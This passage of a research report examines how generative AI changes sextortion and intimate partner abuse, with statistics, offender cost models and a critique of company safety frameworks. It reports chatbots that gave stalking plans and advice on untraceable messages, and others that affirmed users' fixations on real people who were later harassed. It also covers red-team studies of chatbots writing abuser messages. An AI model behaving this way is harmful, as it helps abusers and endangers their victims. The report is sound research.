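Because the factors multiply, raising any one of them by half raises income by half. Better images can raise income only so far, because they persuade some people who would have ignored worse ones but can't make them able to pay. The number of attempts can grow a hundredfold when each costs almost nothing, which is why the emails with no image bring in the most here. If payment companies stopped half the transfers, every total in the table would halve.

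Income per attempt also leaves out the time each attempt takes. If obtaining a genuine image takes hours of conversation and fabricating one takes a minute, an offender could earn more per day from fabricated images, even at less than half the income per attempt. Generative tools may therefore matter to organised offenders mainly because they save time, which would make the number of victims grow faster than the income from each.

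### Growth since 2022

NCMEC (2026) received more than 36,000 reports of financial sextortion of children in 2024 and more than 50,000 in 2025. By contrast, Thorn's *Trends in Financial Sextortion* (2024), written with NCMEC, cites a study of sextortion reports from 2013 to 2016 in which only 7% of offenders demanded money and 78% wanted more sexual images.

A change in the law explains some of the recent rise. American platforms have long had to report child sexual abuse material that they find, but they didn't have to report online enticement, the category that includes sextortion, until the REPORT Act of May 2024. The first full year under the new rule was 2025. Most reports come from platforms, and NCMEC's two totals don't separate these from reports by the public. Reports from children and their parents alone would be a better guide to the trend, since the Act didn't change their duties.

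Counts of sextortion reports also depend on how analysts label them. Thorn used software to search sample weeks for cases that NCMEC's staff had not marked as sextortion. In the 2022 samples it identified 4,366 cases, of which NCMEC had marked 44%. With these methods, Thorn estimated an average of 812 reports a week in the year to August 2023, or about 42,000 a year. That is more than NCMEC's count for 2024, although Thorn included other kinds of sextortion and may have counted some children twice. Some of the later growth in the official figures may come from better labelling.

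British figures also rose. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that works to remove child sexual abuse imagery from the internet, investigated 30 suspected cases in all of 2022 and 191 in the first half of 2023, according to its *Hotline reports ‘shocking’ rise in the sextortion of boys* (2023). In 2025 it confirmed illegal images in 397 sextortion reports, 127% more than in 2024 (IWF, *Sexually Coerced Extortion*). Most of these came through Report Remove, which the charity runs with the helpline Childline so that under-18s can have sexual images of themselves blocked. By October 2026 the service had already received more sextortion reports that year than in all of 2025, according to IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*. Publicity for the service has probably contributed to the rise.

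Offenders' behaviour could also be lowering the counts. NCMEC notes that many offenders now move victims more quickly to encrypted apps, some of which report little or nothing.

The timing makes it unlikely that generative AI started the wave of sextortion. Thorn dates the wave to the beginning of 2022, when undressing apps were not yet widespread. McNulty says that NCMEC noticed in late 2023 that the blackmail was taking hours rather than days or longer. AI may have contributed, but an offender who follows a standard routine can also move quickly with a genuine image.

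### Shared instructions

Raffile and colleagues traced nearly all financial sextortion of minors to the Yahoo Boys, a loose network of West African fraudsters, mostly in Nigeria. Members had openly posted guides and ready-made messages on popular video and document sites, where the posts drew more than half a million views. According to the report, the tenfold increase in cases over 18 months was a "direct result" of these posts.

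There is good evidence that offenders use the guides. Victims received messages with the same wording as the guides, and the same material appears in court filings from a case in which the defendants allegedly took more than $2.5 million in Bitcoin. The most popular messages had been public since 2021, shortly before the wave began. Some commenters on the videos asked for the materials and for lessons.

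It is much harder to show that the guides created new offenders. The view counts include researchers, journalists and curious people, and some of the users were experienced fraudsters switching from another scam. Edwards and Hollely cite earlier research that found blackmail tutorials in underground forums by 2019, so instructions alone did not always cause a surge. The difference may have been that anyone could now come across such tutorials on a mainstream site.

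The claim about who is responsible is also too strong. Thorn's analysis of reports supports a West African origin, but it found two main countries, Nigeria and Côte d'Ivoire, whose offenders used somewhat different tactics. WeProtect Global Alliance's *A web of deceit* (2024) names the same network but takes the attribution from Raffile and colleagues, so it isn't independent confirmation. In Edwards and Hollely's reports from 2022 onwards, 63% of the locations where victims had to send money were in the Philippines. The victims in those reports were probably mostly adults, so different networks may specialise in different age groups.

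Instruction has since become a business. O'Brien, in the Australian news outlet The Nightly, describes "scam schools" that advertise on social media and teach recruits several kinds of fraud, including sextortion with deepfake nudes. Fake images are one technique among many in such a course, which also teaches recruits how to find victims and collect money. The IWF has found guides that explain how to make victims produce more sexual material, so instructions also spread forms of sextortion in which money is secondary.

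A guide reduces the skill an inexperienced person needs to commit extortion. Someone with only an undressing app can make an image but may not know how to turn it into money.

### How many cases involve a fabricated image

No source gives a reliable share of sextortion cases that involve AI-made images, and the closest figures count different things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI-enabled crime in general are limited.

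| Source | Cases | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorn and NCMEC | Sextortion reports, 2020 to 2023, that describe how the offender got the image | Hacking or a fake image of any kind | About 17% |
| Thorn's survey | 285 people who experienced sextortion as minors | The offender made a deepfake nude | 13% |
| Thorn's survey | The same people | The offender used someone else's photo and claimed it was the victim | 23% |
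| Report Remove, 2025 | 1,894 reports of all kinds | The child believed that at least some of the imagery was faked | 21% |

The 17% is an upper limit on the share of fake images among the reports it covers, because it also includes hacking. Many reports are only a few sentences long and leave out where the image came from. Children who never sent an image have more reason to mention that, so fakes may be overrepresented among the reports that give a source. But the data end in August 2023, and the tools have improved since.

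The 13% in Thorn's survey is 37 people, and sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 9% to 17%. Nearly twice as many said the offender had passed off another person's photo as theirs, which needs no software. The two groups may overlap because victims could choose more than one answer. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports that some victims face only a threat to create a fake, and the threat itself requires no tool.

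Report Remove's figure needs the most care. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) explains that children have been able to mark imagery as faked since 2025, and that this covers any kind of image editing as well as AI. It records what the child believed. In 2025 there were 397 such reports, and in the first half of 2026 there were 420, so they came in at about twice the earlier rate. (The 397 sextortion reports that the IWF confirmed in 2025 are a separate count that happens to give the same number.)

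These children had not necessarily experienced sextortion. According to IWF's *Analysis of Report Remove*, analysts confirmed illegal imagery in 1,175 reports from 2025. Of these, 394 showed signs of sextortion and 221 contained imagery that the child believed was fake, but the charity doesn't say how many reports were in both groups. The share of sextortion cases involving a suspected fake could therefore be anywhere from zero to 56%. If suspected fakes were as common in sextortion reports as in the rest, it would be about 19%, or 74 cases. The true figure may well be lower, because 98% of the sextortion reports came from boys, whom offenders typically trick into sending a real picture.

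According to Axios, reports to NCMEC involving generative AI rose by 1,325% between 2023 and 2024, but that count covers every kind of child exploitation, so it does not show whether sextortion rose.

All these figures combine organised criminals with people the victim knows, and generative tools may matter more to the latter. Of the young people in Thorn's survey who had experienced sextortion, 36% knew the offender in person and 38% thought the offender was another minor. Former partners often have real images already, but a classmate usually doesn't, and he can't pose as a stranger as easily as a practised fraudster can. An undressing app may therefore give him something to threaten with for the first time. Victims who knew the offender described demands to stay in a relationship more often than demands for money, so having no way to collect money wouldn't stop him. Thorn asked the same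 people how the offender had obtained the image and whether they knew him offline, so comparing the two answers would show whether the 37 deepfake cases came mainly from strangers or from people the victims knew.

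## Intimate partner violence: abuse by someone who already has access

An abusive partner starts with most of what a sextortion offender has to obtain by deception. He often knows the victim's passwords, routine, friends and fears. He may share her home or pay her phone bill, and he may already have real intimate pictures of her. He usually wants control over her rather than money. Generative tools are therefore less useful to him than to a stranger, except when they do something his access can't, such as produce a picture or recording of something that never happened.

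### Methods that needed only ordinary access

Research from before generative AI became widespread gives a baseline. Freed, Palmer and colleagues (2018), in *A Stalker’s Paradise*, held 11 focus groups with 39 survivors of partner abuse in New York City and interviewed 50 professionals who worked with survivors, including social workers, lawyers and police officers. The participants described 27 kinds of attack, which the researchers sorted into four groups:

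- using ownership of the victim's phone or account, for example to track her or cut off her service;
- getting into devices or accounts that belong to her;
- sending her harmful messages or posting about her;
- exposing private information, including intimate images.

Of the 89 participants, 49 brought up harassment on social media, and at least 25 had experience of cases involving intimate images. Twenty described abusers who had bought the victim's phone, and 28 described victims who had shared their passwords while the relationship was still good. These figures don't show what share of abusers used each method, because they count people who raised a subject, and one professional could be speaking about many clients. The survivors were all women who had sought help, and all but one had left the abuser's home or probably had.

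Freed and colleagues call the typical offender a "UI-bound adversary" (UI means user interface). He enters the correct password, or makes the victim unlock her phone, and then uses only the menus that any user sees. A system that checks passwords treats him as the owner, even while he deletes her evidence of abuse. Science News' *How Computer Science Can Help Abuse Survivors* (2026), which discusses the work of Nicola Dell, one of the researchers, also notes that an attacker who knows his target well can get past many security precautions.

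Fifteen participants suspected that an abuser had put spyware on a phone, usually because he knew things he should not have known, but the researchers heard of only three confirmed cases. A shared account or a guessed password could explain much of the rest. Even the spyware was ready-made and needed little skill to install, so by 2018 neither difficulty nor price did much to stop someone from monitoring a partner.

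Blocking an abusive partner can also be dangerous. Criminologists usually worry that a blocked offender will switch to another tool, but an abusive partner may turn to physical violence. Freed and colleagues warn that removing spyware can provoke an attack because it cuts off the abuser's access. Some survivors put up with harassing messages because they feared something worse.

### What offenders say and how common the abuse is

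Most of this research relies on victims, but some would-be abusers discuss their methods openly. Tseng, Bellini and colleagues (2020), in *The Tools and Tactics Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance*, studied five online forums where people discussed monitoring a partner, three of them devoted to infidelity. According to Input's *Americans are obsessed with digitally stalking their loved ones*, thousands of people took part, and one popular forum received a new post about every 15 minutes. A few participants claimed to record all the internet traffic in their homes, which surprised the researchers. Others tricked partners with false identities or hired private investigators.

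On an infidelity forum, surveillance can look like a response to the partner's wrongdoing. Sykes and Matza call this kind of reasoning "denial of the victim", and other members may agree with it. Forum posts are weak evidence of behaviour, however, because some posters boast and others only ask questions.

Technology-facilitated abuse is widespread. Powell, Flynn and Hindes (2022), in *Technology-facilitated abuse*, report a national study of Australian adults. According to The Conversation's *Half of Australians will experience technology facilitated abuse in their lifetimes*, 51% of the 4,562 people surveyed had experienced at least one abusive behaviour and 34% had experienced monitoring or control. Among victims, 37% said the person responsible was a current or former partner. In Monash Lens' *Half of Australians have experienced technology-facilitated abuse in their lifetimes*, the researchers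 add that 23% of adults admitted having abused someone in this way. That figure includes people who did so only once and abuse of any victim, so it is far larger than the share who use technology to control a partner.

Women and men differed more in how severe the abuse was than in how common it was. ANROWS, the Australian research organisation that published the study, reports that among victims, 40% of women and 32% of men had been abused by a partner or former partner. Women were twice as likely to say the abuse had made them afraid (26% against 13%), and more likely to have been abused repeatedly by the same person (31% against 19%).

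Flynn, Hindes and Powell also interviewed 20 victims and 10 offenders for a companion study. According to ANROWS (2022), the two studies' main finding on motive was that offenders wanted to gain or keep control over the victim. People who make sexual deepfakes most often report curiosity and joking instead. This difference may be partly real, but it may also arise because the Australian research included victims, who are more likely than offenders to describe the abuse as control.

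### What generative tools could add

The older methods are a baseline for the new ones. The table shows how generative AI is likely to contribute to each kind of abuse.

| Use | What abusers did before | What a generative tool mainly adds |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images | Shared real pictures, or passed off pictures of someone else as the victim | A new ability, if the abuser has no real picture |
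| Voice recordings | Impersonated the victim in writing, or used genuine recordings | A new ability |
| False messages | Wrote from the victim's own accounts | Little |
| Harassment and impersonation | Wrote the messages themselves, or got others to join in | Saved effort |
| Planning | Relied on what they knew, web searches and forums | Saved effort, mostly for people who know the victim less well |
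| Justification | Made their own excuses, or looked for agreement from friends and forums | Encouragement |

### Sexual deepfakes of partners

Surveys show that current and former partners are common targets of sexual deepfakes, and two of the Australian interviewees had made them in revenge. In late 2025, the British domestic abuse charity Refuge listed deepfakes among its survivors' experiences, alongside apps for secretly monitoring phones and control over online banking, but it did not say how many cases involved deepfakes.

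Kevin Butler, whose team studied the 4chan and Reddit communities, told the University of Florida that abusers can use real or synthetic images to stop a partner from leaving, reporting violence or seeking custody of children. Many abusers already have a real picture of their partner.

An image generator matters more to a man whose partner never let him take intimate pictures. Freed and colleagues found that before generative AI, some abusers passed off images of other people as the victim. A friend who looked closely might notice that the face was wrong, but an undressing app keeps the victim's face. Refusing to be photographed therefore no longer protects her, and neither does making a former partner delete the pictures he had.

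No survey shows how large this group is. Most of the Australians interviewed about making deepfakes had also abused real images, but it is unclear from the published account whether they had real images of the person they deepfaked. Researchers could survey people who had made a fake of a partner and ask whether they already had a real intimate picture of her. If most said no, the tools would be enabling abuse that was not possible before.

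### Cloned voices and false evidence

Well-documented cases of cloned voices used against partners are hard to find. The stalking cases in *Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) involve text, but the report is about chatbots, so it would probably miss cloned recordings. Voice cloning gives abusers a new ability, since someone with a victim's password could always write as her but could not easily speak as her. A partner is also likely to have plenty of recordings of her voice to clone.

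Cloned voices can fool people who do not know the speaker, so a fake recording might convince an official or an employer more easily than a relative of the victim. It might also harm the victim in a custody dispute, where each parent has reason to accuse the other and the people deciding have not met either of them before.

Fabricated text adds much less, because an abuser with access to the victim's real account can send messages from it without AI, and those are more convincing than a forged screenshot. One survivor in New York told Freed and colleagues that her abuser had contacted potential employers in her name and sabotaged her job meetings.

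*Anticipating and Responding to Emerging Forms of Technology-facilitated Gender-Based Violence* (Kim, 2026) summarises a laboratory experiment that tested commercial AI products with four invented scenarios. In one, an abuser generates material to make a victim doubt her own memory. The researchers identified weaknesses in the products but did not observe real abusers.

### Chatbots that write and plan

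The clearest court case involves a former friend, not a partner. McGlynn and colleagues describe an offender in the United States convicted of stalking and harassment, who had set up chatbots that posed as the victim. The offender gave the chatbots personal details, such as her work history and her husband's name, and used them to invite men to her home, and strangers drove there.

Abusers were already causing the same harm without AI by 2018. A case manager told Freed and colleagues about a victim whose abuser sent more than 25 people to ring her doorbell each night. Chatbots reduced the work of impersonating a victim, because they can hold many conversations while the abuser sleeps and he no longer has to answer each stranger himself. The offender's knowledge of the victim made the impersonation convincing, and a former partner would usually know even more.

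Chatbots can also help with planning. McGlynn and colleagues report that investigators asked a widely used chatbot how to stalk a former partner, and it produced a staged plan that ended with how the stalking might turn violent. When they asked about a university classmate, it used public information about her to make the plan more specific. This help is least useful to a former partner, who already knows where the victim works and whom she sees. It could save an acquaintance hours of collecting the same information.

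Emma Pickering, who leads Refuge's technology-abuse team, told McGlynn and colleagues that chatbots had answered its test questions about stalking someone secretly and sending untraceable messages, and had volunteered further suggestions. A former partner whom a court has ordered to stay away could use such advice to avoid detection. But at least 18 of Freed and colleagues' participants had already described abusers using fake social media accounts, so a chatbot would mostly help abusers find a method faster.

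These tests measure what a chatbot will produce when asked, not how often abusers ask or whether they act on the reply. Research on those questions has barely started. McGlynn and colleagues reviewed more than 2,300 studies and found only 12 that dealt with chatbots and violence against women and girls, half of them about a single companion chatbot.

### Chatbots that agree with the offender

Encouragement may be the most important thing a chatbot adds to partner abuse, though it is not among the five features of ease, price, speed, realism and anonymity. Journalists at Futurism identified at least ten cases in which chatbots, mainly ChatGPT, reinforced a user's fixation on a real person. Some replies supported the belief that the user and the target shared a special bond, and others supported the belief that the target had wronged the user. Some of the users went on to harass, stalk or abuse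 the target. McGlynn and colleagues also cite a *Rolling Stone* report on a man convicted of stalking many women. His screenshots show ChatGPT replies that affirmed his delusions about the women while he was threatening them.

Ten cases are too few to show that chatbots increase stalking. ChatGPT had reached roughly a tenth of the world's adults by July 2025, so some stalkers would be heavy users even if it had no effect on them. The transcripts are better evidence than the number of cases because they include replies that supported the user's delusion. But the user might have done the same without those replies. A person already fixated on someone may keep asking until he gets the answer he wants.

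Encouragement may also occur in more ordinary relationships. *Chapter One*, an online essay by a survivor, jessmaeve, describes a partner who used AI to "analyse" the relationship, including transcripts, until his suspicion turned into control. This is a single account that nobody has independently verified. But image-abuse research would miss a case like this, since the partner used an everyday chatbot and needed no fake picture.

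Asking a chatbot about a partner is not unusual in itself. For *Chat, Should I Leave Him?*, Tseng and Liang (2026) collected 90 prompts from 25 people who used AI for advice about sex, dating and relationships. They did not specifically recruit abusers, so the study can't show how often such advice helps someone control a partner.

Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026), in *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, tested how readily six chatbots would write messages in an abuser's voice justifying digital abuse, such as tracking or threats. The 320 scenarios varied the relationship, the kind of abuse, whether the victim had ever consented and how strongly she resisted. The researchers worded each scenario five ways, so each chatbot received 1,600 requests.

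Four of the six models refused fewer than 1% of the requests. ChatGPT 5.2 refused 91.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 96.6%, but both complied more often when the victim was a partner. ChatGPT complied with 19.1% of requests about a long-term partner and 3.4% of those about a stranger. Claude complied with 30 of 320 requests about a wife or live-in partner and one of 320 about a stranger.

The researchers then wrote 300 pairs of requests that differed only in the description of the victim. Describing her as a partner instead of a stranger or acquaintance made ChatGPT comply 4.4 times as often and Claude 10.8 times as often. The researchers chose more of these pairs from the kinds of scenario in which the systems had already failed, so the ratios measure the effect of the label and not how often an ordinary user would succeed. They ran the tests in December 2025, and both companies have since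 released newer models.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that one possible cause is that text about intimate relationships mixes affection with control, which may make a harmful request harder to recognise. They also argue that chatbots change the theory of neutralisation, which did not consider the effort of producing excuses, because a chatbot can now produce them in seconds.

This probably overstates how much chatbots change, because an excuse such as "I was worried about her" is easy to think of without one, and infidelity forums already offered sympathy. A chatbot differs from a forum mainly in that it replies privately and immediately, with no other members to object. It may also seem more impartial than a friend. Researchers could test whether this matters by asking men on programmes for abusive partners whether they had consulted a chatbot before or after an incident. Consulting one beforehand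 would better fit the idea that chatbots encourage abuse, while consulting one afterwards would look more like a search for an excuse.

A chatbot can also strengthen an abuser's control even if he never uses it, by making it easier for his victim to obey him. Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026), in *Same violence, different answer*, gave seven models a request from a fictional woman whose boyfriend wanted to track her location. She asked for help writing a letter that apologised for refusing and took all the blame. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 never wrote the letter in any of the nine languages tested. The other five refused more than three times as often in English as in Chinese, and some replies criticised the boyfriend's demand but still included a letter giving in to it.

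### Whether AI's share is small

Ordinary phones and accounts may remain the main means of partner abuse, which would make a focus on deepfakes and chatbots misleading. Recent figures from Refuge fit that objection. The Independent's *Abuse involving smartwatches and rings rising at 'alarming' rate, charity warns* reports that referrals to Refuge's specialist team rose from 512 in 2024 to 829 in 2025, and that the charity attributed the rise to wearable technology. Pickering told Forensic Focus, in *Emma Pickering, Head Of Technology-Facilitated Abuse And Economic Empowerment, Refuge*, that abusers had inferred women's movements from their step counts and followed them through linked cloud accounts. These methods match the "UI-bound adversary" described in 2018, who works through ordinary user interfaces, though the devices are newer.

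The team also handles economic abuse, so its totals include more than technology abuse. Today's Family Lawyer's *Refuge data reveals 78% rise in tech and economic abuse referrals* reports 967 referrals from April 2025 to March 2026, up from 542 a year earlier, with the share involving economic abuse rising from 37% to 43%. Referrals without economic abuse rose from about 340 to about 550, or roughly 60%. Growth in economic abuse can't explain the whole increase, but staff may also have become better at recognising and referring technology abuse.

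None of these figures separates cases that involved generative AI from the rest. The objection is probably right about monitoring, the most common behaviour in the Australian survey, because a shared account is already more useful for that than a chatbot could be. It is weaker for sexual images and voices, because the tools can do something that access alone did not allow. It also barely applies to encouragement, which would not show up in a list of devices and accounts.

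Case records could answer part of the question if staff noted whether the abuser had used a generative tool, what he used it for and whether he could have done the same without it. There would be enough cases to detect a change. In an invented example, if 5% of 967 referrals involved a fabricated image or recording, sampling error would be about 1.4 percentage points either way, so a rise to 10% the next year would be easy to detect. But victims don't always know what the abuser used, and the count would miss a man who consults a chatbot in private.

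A repeat of the Australian survey could cover some of those men. Keeping the 2022 questions and adding some about AI would show whether people who used AI against a partner also admitted older methods. A large group who admitted only AI-assisted abuse would suggest that the tools had drawn in new offenders.

The best evidence on whether chatbots encourage abusers would be dated chat logs from stalking and domestic abuse prosecutions, compared with the dates of the offences. Researchers would need to check whether the abuse became more frequent or severe after the chatbot began to agree with the offender, and compare those cases with similar ones in which the offender had never consulted a chatbot. The share of offenders who had used a chatbot would not be enough evidence, because it will rise as more people use chatbots to write everyday messages.

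## Building a threat model for ordinary offenders

A threat model describes who might misuse a system, how they would do it and how much harm would follow. For weapons, the hard part is usually judging whether an AI model would let someone succeed. Almost anyone can already make a sexual deepfake, so a threat model for ordinary offenders has to predict how many people will choose to make one.

### When a person offends

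The evidence on effort, price, realism and punishment fits a simple rule. A person offends when

expected reward > effort + price + expected punishment + moral discomfort.

Expected punishment is how likely the offender thinks he is to get caught, multiplied by how bad he thinks the consequences would be. Moral discomfort is how wrong the act still feels to him after he has made his excuses, and it depends less on the tool than on what he hears from his friends, the platform or a chatbot.

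These quantities need a common unit, such as minutes of the offender's time. In an invented example, a man would spend up to 30 minutes making a fake of a colleague as a joke if nothing deterred him. The tool's price lowers that limit by 5 minutes, the risk of punishment by 2 and his moral discomfort by 15, which leaves 8. He would use a tool that takes 5 minutes but not one that takes 10. If a friend then persuades him that fakes hurt nobody, and his discomfort falls to 7 minutes, his limit rises to 16 and he would use the slower tool too.

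### How effort changes the number of offenders

People differ in how much effort they will put into making a sexual deepfake. For illustration, suppose that 100,000 mildly inclined people would give up after 10 minutes on average, that 100 determined people would give up after 1,000 minutes on average, and that the limits in each group follow an exponential distribution, in which most people's limits are below the average and a few are far above it.

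The share of a group that will accept a task of *t* minutes is then e^(−t/m), where *m* is the group's average and e is about 2.718. For a task of 120 minutes, the number of offenders is

100,000 × e^(−12) + 100 × e^(−0.12) ≈ 0.6 + 88.7 ≈ 89.

For a task of one minute, it is

100,000 × e^(−0.1) + 100 × e^(−0.001) ≈ 90,484 + 99.9 ≈ 90,600.

| Minutes needed | Mildly inclined people who offend | Determined people who offend | Total |
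|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 1 | 89 | 89 |
| 60 | 248 | 94 | 342 |
| 30 | 4,979 | 97 | 5,076 |
| 10 | 36,788 | 99 | 36,887 |
| 1 | 90,484 | 100 | 90,584 |

The effect of saving ten minutes depends on how long the task took before. Cutting the time from 120 minutes to 110 adds about two offenders, while cutting it from 11 minutes to one adds about 57,000. The number of determined offenders hardly changes in either case, so a company that tested the faster tool only on determined people would conclude that it made little difference.

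The typical offender also changes as the time needed to make a deepfake falls. At 120 minutes almost every offender is determined, but at one minute only about one in 900 is. Studies of people who made deepfakes when it was hard may therefore be of little use for understanding those who make them now.

### What the example leaves out

The results depend on numbers that nobody has measured. When the offence takes one minute, the assumed average limit of 10 minutes matters little. If the average were 5 minutes, about 82,000 of the mildly inclined people would offend, and if it were 20, about 95,000 would. When the offence takes 30 minutes, the same change moves the figure from about 250 to 22,300. The size of the mildly inclined group matters however long the offence takes, and surveys can't supply it because they measure what people have done, not how much trouble they would have taken. The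 exponential curve is also only a convenience. If most people's limits were close to 10 minutes, the number of offenders would jump near that point as the time required fell, instead of rising gradually.

The example also treats the reward as fixed. If part of the reward is novelty, as the Australian interviews suggest, it will shrink as more people use the tool. For hobbyists who enjoy mastering the software, effort may be part of the reward, so an easier tool could deter a few of them.

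The example assumes that each person decides alone, but people influence one another. Suppose a tool takes 30 minutes to use, and about 5,000 of the mildly inclined people would use it. Suppose also that for every 1% of the group that offends, the average time members are willing to spend rises by one minute, because offending starts to look normal. The first 5,000 offenders raise the average to 15 minutes, which brings the total to about 13,500 offenders and raises the average again. The total settles at about 68,000, with no change in the tool. The strength of this influence is invented, but a model that ignores it could badly underestimate abuse in a year group at school or a group chat.

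Finally, the time needed should include finding the tool. With those corrections, the rule is still useful for comparing designs of a product, since the same unknown inclinations apply to each, but it is much less useful for forecasting the number of offenders.

### What companies' thresholds measure

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks commit a company to stronger safeguards when one of its models reaches a capability threshold. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on the report, which reviews the evidence on advanced AI and makes no policy recommendations.

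Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a risk must meet five criteria before the company, which makes ChatGPT, will set thresholds for it:

1. There is a plausible route from the capability to severe harm.
2. The company can measure the capability.
3. The harm would be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
4. The risk is "net new", meaning that people could not cause the same harm with the tools of about 2021.
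5. The harm is immediate or impossible to undo.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, limits its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) to catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems. It deals with other harms through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers misuse for weapons, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation, and risks from AI research and from models that pursue goals of their own.

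OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy Californian and European law. It sets a lower threshold for severe harm, but the threshold still concerns large events rather than ordinary offending. Its "loss of control" category includes a model that acts on its own in a way that would be extortion if a person did it. A person who uses a model to extort money from someone falls under none of the framework's four categories, unless the case is part of something much bigger.

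| Framework | Risks that its thresholds cover | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; manipulation; loss of control | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident |
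| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Catastrophe |
| Google | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; cyberattacks; manipulation; AI research and misaligned models | Severe harm, with a lower tier for significant harm |
| xAI, as Bengio and colleagues summarise it | Malicious use, including weapons and cyberattacks; loss of control | Heightened safeguards for cases such as large-scale violence or terrorism |
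| Cohere, as Bengio and colleagues summarise it | Malicious use, including child sexual exploitation; harm in ordinary use, such as illegal discrimination | Graded from low to very high |

Cohere, a Canadian company, is an exception. Bengio and colleagues conclude that nonconsensual sexual images get less emphasis than other risks. xAI based its thresholds on scores from public tests of dangerous capabilities, and Grok's image editing would not have affected those scores.

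These frameworks do consider beginners. OpenAI's lower biological threshold covers models that give meaningful help to "novice" actors, people with only a basic technical background, in making a known threat. Anthropic has a similar threshold. But the tests assume the beginner wants to make a weapon and measure whether he would succeed. OpenAI's higher threshold for cyberattacks is whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named the first model to reach it in September 2026. Tests like these suit rare, determined attackers who lack ability, whereas ordinary offenders are numerous, weakly motivated and already able to offend.

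OpenAI's testing of an image editor shows the difference. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* acknowledges that, without safeguards, greater realism could allow more convincing sexual deepfakes. But to check the model against its framework, OpenAI had it answer questions about biology and hacking by writing its reasoning and answers inside pictures. Neither of the model's two versions reached a threshold. OpenAI tested sexual content separately, as a matter of product policy.

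OpenAI may change its approach. In August, the company announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The reasons it gave were a powerful model's hacking ability and a security breach by another model, not abuse of individuals.

### Marginal risk when people don't go looking

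Companies also consider a model's marginal risk, the harm it adds to what people can already do. Google, for example, treats the marginal risk of releasing a model as probably low if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)* quotes a company that applies a stricter version, reserving its highest risk level for a model that would "uniquely enable" a threat.

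The number of offenders depends on effort as well as on what is possible. That standard would therefore miss the risk a new image editor adds by making sexual deepfakes easier to create, since undressing apps already make them possible. Suppose that in the worked example, finding and using an undressing site takes 10 minutes, so about 36,900 people offend. A popular chatbot then adds an editing feature that does the same in one minute, and the total rises to about 90,600. The feature's marginal risk is about 53,700 offenders, even though it makes nothing new possible. If everyone already knew of another tool that took one minute, its marginal risk would be close to zero.

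This also means one company can achieve more by acting alone. Google notes that some safeguards lose much of their value unless the whole industry adopts them, and Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends to everyone. This reasoning is sound for weapons, because a determined attacker needs only one unprotected model, but someone only mildly inclined to offend may not look for one. If the chatbot in the example refused, those 53,700 people would not offend, even with the undressing site still available.

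Marginal reasoning has another weakness when several companies use it. Once one company has released a permissive one-minute tool, a second or third adds few offenders, so each later company can truthfully describe its own marginal risk as low. Only the first release looks harmful, and withdrawing any one tool would seem pointless because the others would remain. It is therefore better to estimate the combined effect of all such tools as well as the effect of each.

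OpenAI's "net new" criterion covers harms that the same kind of offender could not already cause at the same scale and cost. Sexual deepfakes would arguably meet it, because in 2021 a schoolboy could not easily make one from a single photograph for free. They would also arguably meet the criteria that a harm be plausible, measurable and irreversible. Only the severity criterion clearly excludes them.

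### A threat model for an image-editing feature

A company that plans to let users edit photographs of people could work through seven steps before release.

The company starts with the people who will have access to the feature rather than an imagined attacker. It estimates how many are teenagers, how many will try the feature out of curiosity and how many may have a grudge against someone they know. Surveys of offenders suggest that misuse as a joke or experiment will be more common than planned revenge.

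**Default requests.** Testers then try what an inexperienced person would ask for, in plain words, and record the first result. Most safety tests use harder requests. For its system card, OpenAI used requests designed to produce images that break its rules, and warned that the results do not show how often such requests arise in practice. In the sexual category, 0.52% of requests to one version of Images 2.5 and 1.04% to the other produced an unsafe image that would have reached the user, compared with 2.07% for the previous model.

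Those percentages fit a test of 193 requests, in which one, two and four images got through. With a sample this small, the true rate for the better version could be nearly 3%, and OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the models. The test also doesn't separate out sexual images of real people. Compromising pictures of real people fall into a category called "other", along with religious satire and attempts to get round the safeguards. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page already lists a system card for version 2.6, so a company has to repeat such tests often.

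To identify possible targets, the company asks whose photographs the feature will accept. Anyone with a classmate's profile picture can upload it, and a filter that recognises celebrities will not protect the classmate. If the feature works on pictures in other people's posts, as Grok's did, every user of the platform is a possible target.

**Reach** covers how many people will see the feature and how many will see its results. A button on the main screen reaches people who would never have searched for it. A tool that publishes its images automatically gives abusive ones an audience, while a tool that returns them privately leaves the user to decide whether to share them.

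**Expected number of abuses.** The company multiplies the number of requests by the share that are abusive and the share of those that succeed. OpenAI says that people create more than 3 billion images a week with its image models, as *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.5 with faster generation and precise editing* (2026) reports. If one request in 10,000 were for a sexual image of a real person, and 1% of those succeeded, the result would be

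3,000,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.01 = 3,000 a week,

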